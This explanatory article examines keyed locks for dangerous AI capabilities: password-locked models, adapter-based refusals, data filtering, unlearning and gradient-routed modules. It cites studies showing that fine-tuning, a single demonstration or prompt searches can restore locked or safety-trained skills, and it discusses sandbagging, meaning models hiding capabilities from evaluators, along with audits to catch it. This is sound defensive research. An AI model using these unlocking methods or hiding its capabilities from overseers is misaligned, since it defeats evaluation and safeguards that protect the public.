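# Government-held keys for dangerous AI capabilities and how well they could hold

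## What it would mean to lock an AI capability with a key

A capability lock makes one ability of an artificial intelligence (AI) model available only to people with a key or permission. For example, anyone could ask the model about tax law or French grammar, but only people with the right credential could use it to find exploitable flaws in software. The idea is appealing because some abilities are dual-use, meaning they can be used to protect or to harm, and withholding them from everyone prevents the good uses along with the harmful ones. In one version, a public authority keeps the key and decides who may use it.

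As of early December 2026, no government is publicly known to hold a cryptographic key to an individual AI capability, though a secret arrangement would not appear in the public record. Researchers have built keyed models in the laboratory, but governments have so far used less precise tools. A US presidential order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to voluntarily give the government access to powerful new models up to 30 days before trusted partners get them, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026). A pending bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems, but the companies would keep the means of carrying it out, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A shutdown order can only close a whole system, whereas a capability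 key would have to unlock one skill for one user and leave everything else alone, which is much harder to engineer.

### How a model holds its abilities

A large language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that combines them with the input text. The developer sets the weights by training the model on text split into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model predicts each next token, and after each batch the developer adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of tokens, the model can translate, write code and answer questions on virology, although nobody entered facts about viruses by hand. Developers then usually add a shorter round of safety training, in which the model learns to refuse requests that look harmful.

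Training produces a file of weights. Five billion weights at two bytes each take up ten gigabytes, and the largest models are far bigger. Anyone who has the file can run the model and alter it. Some developers keep the file on their own servers and let people use the model over the internet (a served model), while others publish it for anyone to download (an open-weight model). Either kind can be trained further through fine-tuning, which repeats the training procedure on a smaller set of examples at a tiny fraction of the original cost. Fine-tuning can add a speciality or undo something the developer put in.

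Encrypting a model file is easy, but encrypting one ability inside it is harder because nobody can point to where the ability is. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) informally define a capability as the ability to perform a particular type of task, and a type of task does not correspond to an identifiable set of weights. In the standard design, each layer multiplies an incoming list of values *x* by a table of weights *W*, using all of *W* whatever the text is about. Training on a passage about how a virus enters a cell changes weights that also carry English syntax and general chemistry. Some models route each token through only a few of many blocks, but Roland and colleagues note that the specialisation that emerges in these blocks does not sort reliably by subject.

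In one experiment that illustrates the overlap, Roland and colleagues trained small models on children's stories, leaving out whole topics, and tested how well each model predicted text on a topic it had never seen. They scored this as a compute ratio, which is the fraction of its training that a model given all the topics needed to predict the text equally well. A model trained without any stories about deadlines still scored 0.65 on them, because much of predicting such a story is just predicting English. The overlap shrank in larger models trained on real scientific text, up to five billion weights, but they have not tested whether that continues at the scale of the leading commercial systems.

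Removing an ability after training, which researchers call unlearning, runs into the same difficulty. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) draws on earlier studies to argue that capabilities are hard to define, hard to trace to particular training data and hard to remove without side effects, and that many unlearning methods mask knowledge instead of deleting it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, calls complete removal the ideal but says that it has so far remained technically elusive. Anyone who wants to lock up virology therefore has to control access to the whole model or train it so that virology knowledge is stored in a separable part of the model.

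### The dual-use dilemma

Suppose a developer has a model with strong virology knowledge, and three customers want to use it: a vaccine laboratory, a biology student, and a buyer the developer knows only as a paid account. All three ask which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise, the question Wybitul uses as his opening example. The laboratory needs the answer to design a vaccine, and the student needs it for an exam. The buyer may be another student, or may want a virus that antibodies don't recognise.

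Something close to this already exists. In April 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, and restricted access to it over biosecurity concerns, as R&D World reported. Britain has since set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government money. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* lists the lab's two objectives as speeding the discovery of medicines and vaccines and preventing AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The same knowledge is useful for developing medicines and for building weapons.

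Wybitul calls requests like the antibody question grey-zone requests. Their harmfulness depends on who is asking and why, which the text does not reveal. A developer can refuse them and turn away the laboratory and the student (over-refusal), or answer them and also help the buyer (under-refusal). The harm from under-refusal goes beyond a single answer, because a patient adversary can split a plainly harmful project into ordinary-looking questions and get each one answered. Making the model harder to trick does not help, because nobody has tricked it.

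He then asks where each existing remedy gets its information about the user. Unlearning uses none, so it takes the knowledge away from the laboratory as well. Safety training makes a model respond to context, but that context is whatever the user typed, and the buyer can claim to work for a vaccine laboratory. Classifiers, which are separate models that block requests or answers they rate as dangerous, mostly have the same weakness.

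Wybitul himself proposes checking the user. The system would refuse grey-zone requests by default, and users would gain access to categories of content by proving something about themselves outside the chat. In his example, basic biology needs no check, gene-editing protocols need proof of identity, and questions about viral surface proteins need a biosafety certificate. Commercial identity checks cost under $2 per user. To estimate how often checks would inconvenience users, he searched the topics of a million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for words such as "virus" and "immune". He found that a very crude system that required verification for every pathogen-related query would affect 0.85% of the conversations.

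That figure is encouraging but somewhat too favorable, because the conversations came from Claude's free and ordinary paid tiers. In a virology department, the share would presumably be many times higher. The proposal is also only a design, which nobody had tested as a whole when he published it. He concedes that it ties real identities to sensitive questions and could shut out researchers in countries that issue no suitable certificate. A biosafety certificate is also good evidence of training but weaker evidence of intent. Whatever one thinks of the remedy, the diagnosis holds up, because telling the three customers apart takes information that the antibody question doesn't contain.

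### Three meanings of "key"

The word "key" covers three different things in this field, and they fail in different ways.

A decryption key is a key in the ordinary cryptographic sense. The developer encrypts the weight file, which is unreadable without the key. The key unlocks the whole model, including both virology and French grammar. It can keep the model from the unknown buyer entirely, but it cannot give the student the model without the virology unless the developer pays to make a second model. A machine also ordinarily has to decrypt the weights before it can run them, and from then on their secrecy depends on how secure that machine is.

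An activation key switches on part of a model, and the rest works without it. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) describes a key that is a compact specification for rearranging a small subset of the weights. The public can download the model and run it for general use, and someone with the key can rearrange those weights to get the restricted skills too. In other prototypes, the key is a password in the prompt. An activation key is the closest of these meanings to a key for one capability, but it is hard to build because of the overlapping weights described in the last few paragraphs.

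A permission is a database entry that records what a user may access. The user proves who they are, the developer's software looks up the entry, and the server answers or refuses the request. This protection depends on the developer's control of its own computers, not on a secret that unlocks the weights. The access programmes that developers started in 2026 for vetted security firms restrict use in this way, and so would Wybitul's scheme. Permissions work only if the developer can reliably tell who is permitted. AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) recounts that in June 2026 Anthropic shut down all access to some of its models because it could not reliably comply with a restriction on foreign nationals.

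The labels on actual systems do not always make clear what protection they offer. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025) presents a model that gives useful answers only when it receives the right key, but the service itself may supply that key. The design assumes that an attacker can send any prompt but cannot reach a secret on the server. The paper describes this as "access control, not cryptographic secrecy of content". This is a reasonable thing to build, but it would be a mistake to rely on it to protect a model that attackers have a copy of.

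### Whom the lock has to keep out

The weakest opponent is an unknown buyer using a model that runs on the developer's servers. He can send and read text, lie, open several accounts and spread a project over many questions, but the developer can watch him, block him and change the safeguards overnight.

Someone who holds the weights is in a far stronger position because they can fine-tune the model, and nobody can monitor them or cut off their access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects the evidence on how fine-tuning affects safety training. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training in a 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2-Chat, an older open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing, and Yang and colleagues needed only about a hundred examples for a similar result. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals.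 Users of a served model get a little of this power when the developer sells fine-tuning as a service, and Zhan and colleagues removed protections from a closed model that way. However, the developer can withdraw that service, which it cannot do with downloaded weights.

Weights can also be stolen. Shah and colleagues treat theft as a separate problem from misuse of the intended service, with separate defences. It is unclear how much theft has already happened. In the December 2026 commentary *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin called it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing weights from American companies, but this is a judgement, not a documented case.

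An insider starts with legitimate access, and could be an engineer at the developer, a clerk at the agency that issues keys, or a technician at the vaccine laboratory who copies the key onto a memory stick. Shah and colleagues want to limit the number of people who can reach the weights on their own authority, and to have staff work through interfaces that the developer can harden. These measures protect the weights but don't stop the technician from copying the key.

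The key-holder can also abuse a lock without breaking it. A government with the only key could keep the capability for its own agencies, give it to favoured firms or deny it to the laboratory for political reasons. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that some models could concentrate large amounts of power if their developers keep the weights closed, and Leicht, in *Locked Down*, fears that state control would place the leading systems with the intelligence services or "capricious political appointees". Cryptography can't protect against a rightful key-holder, so any protection has to come from enforceable rules about who may order the key's use.

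### Four tests for a lock

Any proposed lock has to answer four questions, and doing well on one is no guarantee for the others.

1. Does it stop use without the key? This depends on how hard someone tries. A model may have a skill that it does not display, and researchers call the effort to bring such a skill out elicitation. Roland and colleagues accordingly score a locked subject twice, once as the model stands and once after fine-tuning on 512 text sequences from that subject, about half a million tokens. They describe this as a limited adversary, and expect that with much more data even a model that never trained on the subject would recover part of it. A claim that a lock held is therefore incomplete until it includes the effort it held against.

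2. Does it leave the rest of the model intact? The student should still get a good explanation of how antibodies work. Roland and colleagues measure this too, with separate scores for general ability and for the specialised skills that a given user is supposed to keep. They add a warning that applies to every design: where the wanted and unwanted skills overlap heavily, a clean separation may be impossible by any method. Vaccine research and weapons research are about as awkward a pair as one could choose.

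3. Can the key-holder withdraw a leaked key? With a permission this takes a moment, although the answers already given stay given. With an activation key for published weights, the leaked key goes on working on every copy already downloaded. The developer can issue a new version with a new key, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that developers of open-weight models cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update, and the unknown buyer has every reason not to.

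4. Does it survive release of the weights? The same report says that nobody can recall all existing copies of a model after a public download. A permission fails this test by construction, since the check sits on the server and the copied weights run without it. A decryption key passes for as long as only the scrambled file gets out, and fails with the first readable copy. An activation key for an open-weight model has to pass from the first day, against people who have every number in the file and as much time as they like.

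## Passwords and refusal training inside the model

A developer can train a model to help with a subject only when the prompt contains a password. This needs no special hardware and no change to the model's design. Ordinary refusal training also changes the model's behaviour, but it has no password, so the model refuses everyone. The studies of Llama 2-Chat found that a little fine-tuning undoes such refusals, and researchers have since run similar tests on models with passwords.

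### Building a password-locked model

Researchers first built password-locked models to test ways of bringing out a model's hidden skills. Developers had started to base release decisions on tests for dangerous capabilities, and those tests are misleading when a model has a skill that the testers' prompts fail to bring out. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) studied when fine-tuning would bring out such a skill. They knew of few natural examples, so they hid skills behind a password and then tried to recover them without it.

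They first defined what it means to hide a capability. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some prompt would make it do so without itself supplying the capability. For example, the prompt may ask the model to translate like a professional, but it may not include a French–English dictionary. A capability is hidden from anyone who doesn't know which prompt works.

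The recipe uses a strong model and a weak one. For programming, the strong model was a seven-billion-weight coding model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the weak one was Pythia-1B, which has about one billion weights.

1. The researchers fine-tune the strong model on the task, so that there is a good skill to hide.
2. They fine-tune the weak model to imitate the strong model's answers. It remains bad at the task but now makes a real attempt.
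3. They build a training set with two kinds of example. An ordinary prompt *x* goes with the weak model's answer. A prompt with the password *p* at both ends, *p* + *x* + *p*, goes with the strong model's answer.
4. They train a fresh copy of the original strong model on the whole set.

The finished model programs about as badly as Pythia until someone types the password. The training cannot simply erase the programming skill, because the model must still program well on the training examples that include the password.

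Greenblatt and colleagues did this for four main tasks: writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining bugs in programs, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard general-knowledge benchmark. The sets ranged from about 3,700 to about 15,400 problems, and the researchers set aside a fifth of each for scoring.

### How little training opens the lock

Fine-tuning on demonstrations, which are problems paired with good answers, was the most effective attack. On tasks that call for long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model less to learn from and is easier to memorise.

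Giving each subject its own password did not keep the others locked when the model was trained on one. In one experiment, researchers locked each subject area with a different password and then trained the model on 512 demonstrations from one area. Performance in the other areas usually rose about as high as it did after training on examples from all of them, although results on MMLU varied by subject. If a government held one key for virology and another for software flaws, training that unlocks one may therefore unlock both. Demonstrations from a subject that had never been locked raised performance much less.

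Someone without good demonstrations can try reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a checker marks the attempts, and training makes the correct ones more likely. In one version, the model wrote 640 solutions per round and trained on the best 64, for 50 rounds. This recovered most of the model's skill at writing and criticising code. It worked poorly on mathematics, because a locked model imitating Pythia, a weaker model, almost never found a correct solution to reinforce. It failed completely when the locked model produced only random tokens, so that kind of lock resists reinforcement learning better than one that produces mediocre answers.

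Recovery fell short in other cases too. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, the locked model ended up better than Llama but often far below its performance with the password, however many demonstrations it got. On the criticism task, even good reference answers left a large gap, which closed only with demonstrations from the strong model itself. An outsider wouldn't have those. Greenblatt and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning may not reliably recover a hidden skill that exceeds what human demonstrators can do. This limit gives some protection for the most advanced capabilities, but little for skills with published worked examples.

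The researchers tested whether these locks were easy to open because they had been added to a finished model. They trained toy models of 18 million weights to chain simple functions together, with the lock in place from the first training step. Unlocking these models took two to four times as many demonstrations as unlocking models that were locked after training, but the total was still small.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) later repeated the main result on a model ten times larger, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. A red team prepared versions of the model, some of them password-locked, and a blue team tried to identify the locked ones. Both teams came from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. Prompting did not reliably recover the hidden skills, but training on one correct demonstration of the test in question restored full performance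 in every locked model. Demonstrations from other tests, where the models had not been underperforming, did not work, which fits the earlier finding about subjects outside the lock. Taylor and colleagues warn that skills may be easier to recover from password-locked models than from models that hide them for some other reason.

Developers can strengthen a password lock by adding circuit breaking, a form of training that disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to produce restricted material. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) combined the two. *LOCKET* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025), which compares locking methods, reports that this version resists adversarial prompts that defeat a plain password lock but damages skills that should stay open. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad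 et al., 2026) later tried to recover hidden skills from both kinds of model, with mixed results. On the plain password-locked models, ordinary fine-tuning recovered less than prompting did. A single demonstration therefore does not open every such lock, and the outcome depends on how the developer trained the lock as well as on the attack.

### Hiding a skill and removing it

These locks are easy to open because they hide a capability without removing it. Fine-tuning only has to change when a locked model uses the skill, whereas it has to teach the skill to a model that lacks it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that the two kinds of model may start with identical test scores and both improve with training. They propose telling the two apart by how much information the training has to add.

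Their measure starts from the model's predictions. Before the model trains on an example, it assigns some probability to the correct answer, and the cost of that answer in bits is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability. A fifty-fifty guess costs one bit, and near-certainty costs almost nothing. The excess description length (EDL) of a training run on *n* examples is

EDL = (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ) − *n* × *L*

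where *c*ᵢ is the cost of the *i*-th answer just before the model trains on it, and *L* is the finished model's average cost on new examples. Subtracting the second term leaves out whatever the model still can't predict at the end, so the result counts only what training added that carries over to new cases.

Two training runs can begin and end with the same scores but have very different EDLs. An idealised model that starts by guessing at four-option questions has an initial loss of two bits per answer. If it already has the knowledge and the first example brings it all out, its loss is two bits on that example and zero afterwards, so the EDL is two bits. If it lacks the knowledge and its loss falls steadily from two bits to zero over ten thousand examples, the EDL is about ten thousand bits.

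*Bits That Count* (2026) reports experiments on several model families, with tasks ranging from arithmetic and reading comprehension to complex reasoning. When a model already had a capability, a few bits from a single example could often unlock a large fraction of its best performance. Teaching a model a new capability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

Recovering a capability can also require changing very few weights. According to *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights can recover up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands can recover 95% of it. Ten thousand weights are about one in 700,000 in a seven-billion-weight model. These experiments tested latent skills in general, so the figures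 apply to password locks only by analogy, and a developer who trains specifically against recovery might make it harder. Greenblatt and colleagues did not study such countermeasures.

A public authority needs to know whether a skill is hidden or missing even before anyone attacks the lock. If a developer reports that its model no longer helps with virology, poor answers to an inspector's questions would fit either case. In the auditing game, the blue team had up to 160 person-hours for its first attempt and classified only one of the five models correctly. Permission to train the models raised this to two of five, because a single demonstration sharply improved a locked model that the team had missed. The score stayed low partly because training also improved some models with no hidden skill, which made them look locked. An inspector would need the password, or at least the right to fine-tune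 the model, and even then better performance would not prove that the skill had been hidden. Unlearning and data filtering are meant to remove the skill itself, but they have their own difficulties.

### Turning the trick into access control

Greenblatt and colleagues built their method as a test. Others have developed it into a way of serving different users from one model. In *SudoLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) wanted doctors to get medical answers that the public would not. They argue that a separate model for each group would be expensive to train and maintain. A filter outside the model blocks the whole answer if it mixes public and restricted knowledge, even when the public part would have been enough.

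Liu and colleagues use a string of ten random tokens as the key and put it in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's text. For each medical question, training pairs a detailed answer with a refusal, and rewards the detailed answer if the key is present and the refusal if it isn't. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size of Llama 2's, there are about 10⁴⁵ possible keys, far too many to find the right one by guessing. When they tried ten wrong keys at each of three lengths, the models refused every restricted question.

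The lock also worked well in ordinary use. The version based on Llama 3, with eight billion weights, answered every question it was supposed to answer, and 99.67% of the requests it answered were permitted. Without the key, it scored 63.9 on MMLU, against 65.2 for the original model, and ordinary medical fine-tuning with no lock accounted for most of that loss. However, the public questions in this test had nothing to do with medicine. Telling "Why does my knee hurt?" from a question about car insurance is much easier than separating safe biology from dangerous biology, so the near-perfect score is weak evidence that the lock could make the harder distinction.

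SudoLM's robustness tests cover wrong keys but not fine-tuning, so they don't show whether the lock would hold against someone who has the weights. Key management is also weak. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the key is fixed and that there are only two levels of access. If all doctors share one key and one of them leaks it, the developer has to retrain the model to replace it.

He and colleagues dropped the password partly for this reason. Their system, Locket, is for a chatbot company that sells skills such as mathematics or summarising separately, and paying customers would have a strong incentive to share a password. For each skill they train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes the model refuse that kind of request. When a customer logs in, the server attaches the adapters for every skill they haven't paid for, which takes about a second per adapter. Each adapter is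 less than 2% of the size of the model, and the original weights stay unchanged.

To make the refusals hold up against clever prompts, He and colleagues search at each training step for a small disturbance to the model's internal values that would get it to answer, then train each adapter to refuse despite the disturbance. This made the refusals so strong that a model with several adapters combined answered "Sorry, sorry" to everything. To prevent this, they limit the combined change in each layer. They measure the strength of a change Δ*W* by its spectral norm, ‖Δ*W*‖, which is the most it can stretch any input. If the combined change exceeds a fraction τ of the strongest single adapter's norm, they scale it back to that limit. In one model, τ = 0.8 kept the refusals complete without hurting the skill that was supposed to stay available.

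Tests of Locket by He and colleagues covered mathematics, database queries, summarising and MMLU, mostly with models of seven or eight billion weights. The models refused locked tasks completely, and performance on open tasks fell by at most seven percentage points. The largest losses came from overlap between subjects. Locking MMLU, which includes mathematics questions, cut one model's mathematics score from 28% to 21–23%, depending on what else was locked. Automated attacks that search for prompts to bypass the refusals succeeded at most 5% of the time, against 12% to 97% for most of the password-locked versions that the team built for comparison. The team counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no refusal words, so these rates measure whether the model stopped refusing, not how good its answers were.

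Password locks were also hard to combine. A model with password locks on both mathematics and database queries still solved 35% of the mathematics problems without authorisation, compared with 40% for the original model. A model locked with Locket solved none. Being able to lock several subjects separately would matter at least as much to a public authority as to a company selling chatbot features.

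*Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)*, from December 2025, describes a system that scrambles a model's final hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model calculates a probability for each possible next token. The system multiplies this list by a matrix that reorders the numbers, flips some signs and reflects the result. If the key is supplied, the software applies the inverse operation and the model writes normally. Otherwise, the resulting probabilities are useless. The server derives a new scramble for each request, so someone who works out one of them can't reuse it.

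The tests used two small models, with about 1.5 billion and 3 billion weights, and separate keys for general questions, programming and mathematics. The right key unlocked a role in 91% to 96% of cases, and a wrong key did so in no more than 10%. But the performance tests had only 20 items each, and the scrambling step cut the models' speed by about 40%.

In practice, the scrambling does very little. When a request arrives without a key, the server returns a one-line block message and never runs the model. At that point, a check in the server's software protects the model. The design also relies on the stated assumption that nobody can bypass the scrambling step.

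### What changes when someone has the weights

All of these systems leave the locked capability in the weights. Someone with a copy of a SudoLM model can try to recover the skill by fine-tuning, as Greenblatt and colleagues did, without learning the ten tokens. Locket is even more exposed if the original model file is stolen, because the refusals are in the adapters and the file works without them. K-OTG's scrambling is a separate piece of code, which anyone who controls the machine can leave out. He and colleagues, who developed Locket, acknowledge that an attacker who has the weights can reactivate locked features by fine-tuning, and they limit their claims to customers who can only send prompts and read replies.

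The weakness matters little for those customers. A student who uses a virology model through a website can't train it, even if they know how to fine-tune models. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* adds that a developer whose software stays secure on its own servers can repeat its capability tests as methods improve, and respond if they reveal dangerous capabilities.

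This protection disappears if the developer sells unrestricted fine-tuning of the same model, or if someone steals the model file. Even if neither happens, the lock has to withstand ordinary prompts. A 5% success rate for attacks may be tolerable when the worst outcome is that a customer gets mathematics lessons for free, but it is much harder to accept for advice on altering a virus, because an attacker can try many times and may need only one good answer.

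Keeping the weights on a server also makes the password less important, because the developer can check who is making a request before it reaches the model. A lock inside the model then serves mainly as a backup in case that check fails. An open-weight model has no such check, and the experiments with password-locked models give little reason to expect the lock to hold for long by itself.

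## Capabilities kept in removable parts of the model

Password locks fail against someone who has the weights because the locked skill is still in the file. A developer could instead leave the dangerous subject out of training, or train it into a separate part of the network that can be removed. Researchers treat leaving the subject out as the gold standard, but the model then has no knowledge of it to unlock for people who need it. Removable parts are meant to give most of that protection while keeping the subject available to those people.

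### Leaving a subject out of the training data

Data filtering means deleting texts on a subject before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried it on dual-use biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with the filter and some without.

To build the filter, the researchers used a language model to go through about 15,000 papers on sensitive biology and list technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. Any training document with two or more of these terms counted as suspect. The stricter version dropped every suspect document, about 8% of the main training set and 9% of a smaller, higher-quality set used in the final stage. A less strict version sent suspect documents from the final stage to a small classifier and kept those it judged harmless. Even a version that used the classifier throughout added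 less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

The test was WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote as a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous biological knowledge. The original set is easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scores 46%. On a version without the questions that other models could guess from the options alone, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the strictly filtered one 35%. On a harder version, where the model rates each answer separately, filtering lowered the score from 36% to 24%, about what guessing would give. The average on four general tests fell only slightly with filtering, from 56.1% to 55.5%.

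The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning well. O'Brien and colleagues trained them on sensitive biology papers for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, which took 17 hours on two high-end chips. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps, and the filtered models lasted more than ten times as long as models protected by circuit breaking. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also quickly weakened circuit breaking, while the filtered models' biology scores did not change.

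Resisting 10,000 training steps may not be enough. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training text to be harder to obtain, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. They also describe their attacks as a lower bound on what a determined adversary could do.

A filtered model can still use the missing knowledge when someone puts it in the prompt. The researchers tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, asked with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using it, so the two methods complement each other, but no defence they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The practical harm may be limited because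 someone who can find the right paper can also read it, though a capable model could still help a reader who doesn't understand the paper.

### Unlearning as a cheaper substitute

Filtering produces a model with a fixed set of subjects, so a developer would have to train three models to serve a vaccine laboratory, a security firm and the general public. Unlearning seems to avoid this, because the developer trains one full model and then makes restricted copies of it.

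The restricted copies don't stay restricted for long if someone retrains them. One widely used method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), fine-tunes a finished model to corrupt its internal processing of the unwanted material. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) applied RMU to small models trained on children's stories, to remove what they had learned from stories about forests. Retraining on 64 forest stories undid most of the effect. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) compared removal methods on a larger model, with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia. After RMU had removed biology, retraining on 13 million tokens of biology text restored the model to the level of an ordinary one. Models trained on data with the biology filtered out needed 85 to 92 million tokens to reach that level.

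The figures for the filtered models also show the most protection that any lock inside the weights can provide. An attacker who has the weights and enough biology text can always teach the model the subject again, so even perfect removal only makes unlocking the capability as hard as teaching it.

### Steering what each part learns

Gradient routing is meant to concentrate what a model learns about a subject in a known part of the network. During training, software calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error on the current text. These numbers make up the gradient, which determines how far each weight moves. In ordinary training, every text can change nearly every weight. Cloud and colleagues instead multiply parts of the gradient by a mask that depends on the text. Where the mask is zero, the text doesn't change the corresponding weights.

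The method has three steps: add spare units to some layers, route the unwanted subject to those units during training, and delete them afterwards. The researchers tested it on virology in a model with 700 million weights, routing 20 tokens, such as "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", to 80 units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting the units damaged the whole model, so they repaired it with a little training on general text, then tried to restore its knowledge of virology with two sample documents. Prediction error on the sensitive biology text stayed 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for general text. Leaving the 20 tokens out of the score hardly changed the result, so the units had held more of the subject than those words. But two documents are a weak attack, so the test gives little evidence of how well the method would withstand a serious one.

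The method is appealing mainly because it tolerates bad labels. Developers have to sort billions of documents by machine, and the sorting is crude. Shilov and colleagues point out that when O'Brien's biology classifier catches 98% of the hazardous text, only 44% of what it flags is hazardous. If a filter misses a document, the model learns from it. With gradient routing, the labelled documents first train the reserved units on the subject. Those units then help to predict the unlabelled documents too, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption.

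In the forest-story test, gradient routing removed more than filtering did whenever some labels were missing, but it also somewhat weakened the model's other abilities. When all the labels were present, filtering was the most robust method, and gradient routing resisted retraining no better than RMU after adjustment for the general damage gradient routing had caused.

Shilov and colleagues reduced that damage by sorting the training text into three groups. Text that is clearly about biology changes only the reserved weights. The reserved weights are turned off for text that is clearly about something else, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Text that is hard to classify uses the whole network and can change any part of it. At the end, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

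In tests on Wikipedia, the model with the reserved weights removed was worse at biology than filtered models of the same general ability, even when the filter also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Restoring the subject took 92 million tokens, as many as for the strictest filter. Training needed about 6% more computing to reach the same general performance. In a separate test with English and Spanish stories, less of the unwanted language leaked into the general weights as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. All of these models are much smaller than commercial ones.

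### A module for each subject

Both of these methods discard the reserved part. Roland and colleagues' system, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), keeps it and adds a switch to turn it on or off, so a capability can be locked instead of removed.

GRAM keeps one large core block of weights in every layer and adds a small block beside it for each restricted subject. The small blocks for one subject, taken across all the layers, form that subject's module. If *h* is the list of values coming into a layer, the output of these blocks is

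output = *E*₁(*h*) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*) + … + *m*ₙ*E*ₙ(*h*)

Here *E*₁ is the core block, which is always on. The other *E*s are the subject blocks, and each *m* is a switch set to 1 or 0. When the virology switch is 0, the virology blocks add nothing.

The label on each batch of training text decides which blocks run and which ones learn:

- On general text, the core runs and learns. In some batches (20% in the main experiment), one randomly chosen module runs and learns alongside it.
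- On virology text, the core and the virology module run while the other modules stay off. The module learns from every such batch, but the core learns from only some of them (half in the main experiment).

The random modules in the first rule train the core to work with a module switched on. Without them, in a test on children's stories, the core scored 0.98 on general text when it ran alone but 0.87 with a module switched on, because the modules had never been trained on general text. When a module ran in every general batch, the core came to depend on it and scored only 0.79 alone.

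The second rule is a compromise between security and performance. Letting the core learn from some virology text improves the unlocked model, because the core and the module then work well together, but it also puts some virology in the core, where no switch can turn it off. In the story test, when the core learned from all the restricted text instead of none, the score on unlocked topics rose from 0.88 to 1.04, but the score on locked topics also rose, from 0.69 to 0.89. A developer has to choose how much restricted text the core learns from, and an authority that relies on the lock would want to know how much that was.

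### Reading the scores

All of these scores are compute ratios, with an ordinary model trained on everything as the baseline. During the baseline's training, Roland and colleagues record its prediction error on each subject about a hundred times and fit a smooth curve, *L*(*s*), that gives the error after *s* training steps. For any other model, they look up the step at which the baseline had the same error. The compute ratio is

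CR = (step at which the baseline matched the model's error) ÷ (step at which the baseline reached its own final error)

Suppose the baseline trains for 10,000 steps, and a model with its virology module off predicts virology text as well as the baseline did at step 6,000. Its compute ratio on virology is 6,000/10,000, or 0.6. An ideal lock would score 0, so turning the module off removes only part of the model's ability to predict virology text.

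General English accounts for part of the score, as it did with the stories about deadlines, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that the model can do 60% of what a virologist needs. It is more useful to compare the score with that of a filtered model, which never saw the subject and still scores well above zero. The story experiment, which used four restricted topics and models of about 26 million weights, gives the fullest set of figures. The last column shows the results for the locked topics after an attacker has fine-tuned the model on 128 stories from each.

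| Method | General stories | Unlocked topics | Locked topics | Locked topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Separate experts (DEMix) | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM performs almost the same as filtering in every column. MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains the model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted text, seems tolerable until the attacker fine-tunes the model, which restores almost all of its knowledge of the locked topics.

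### Tests on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics

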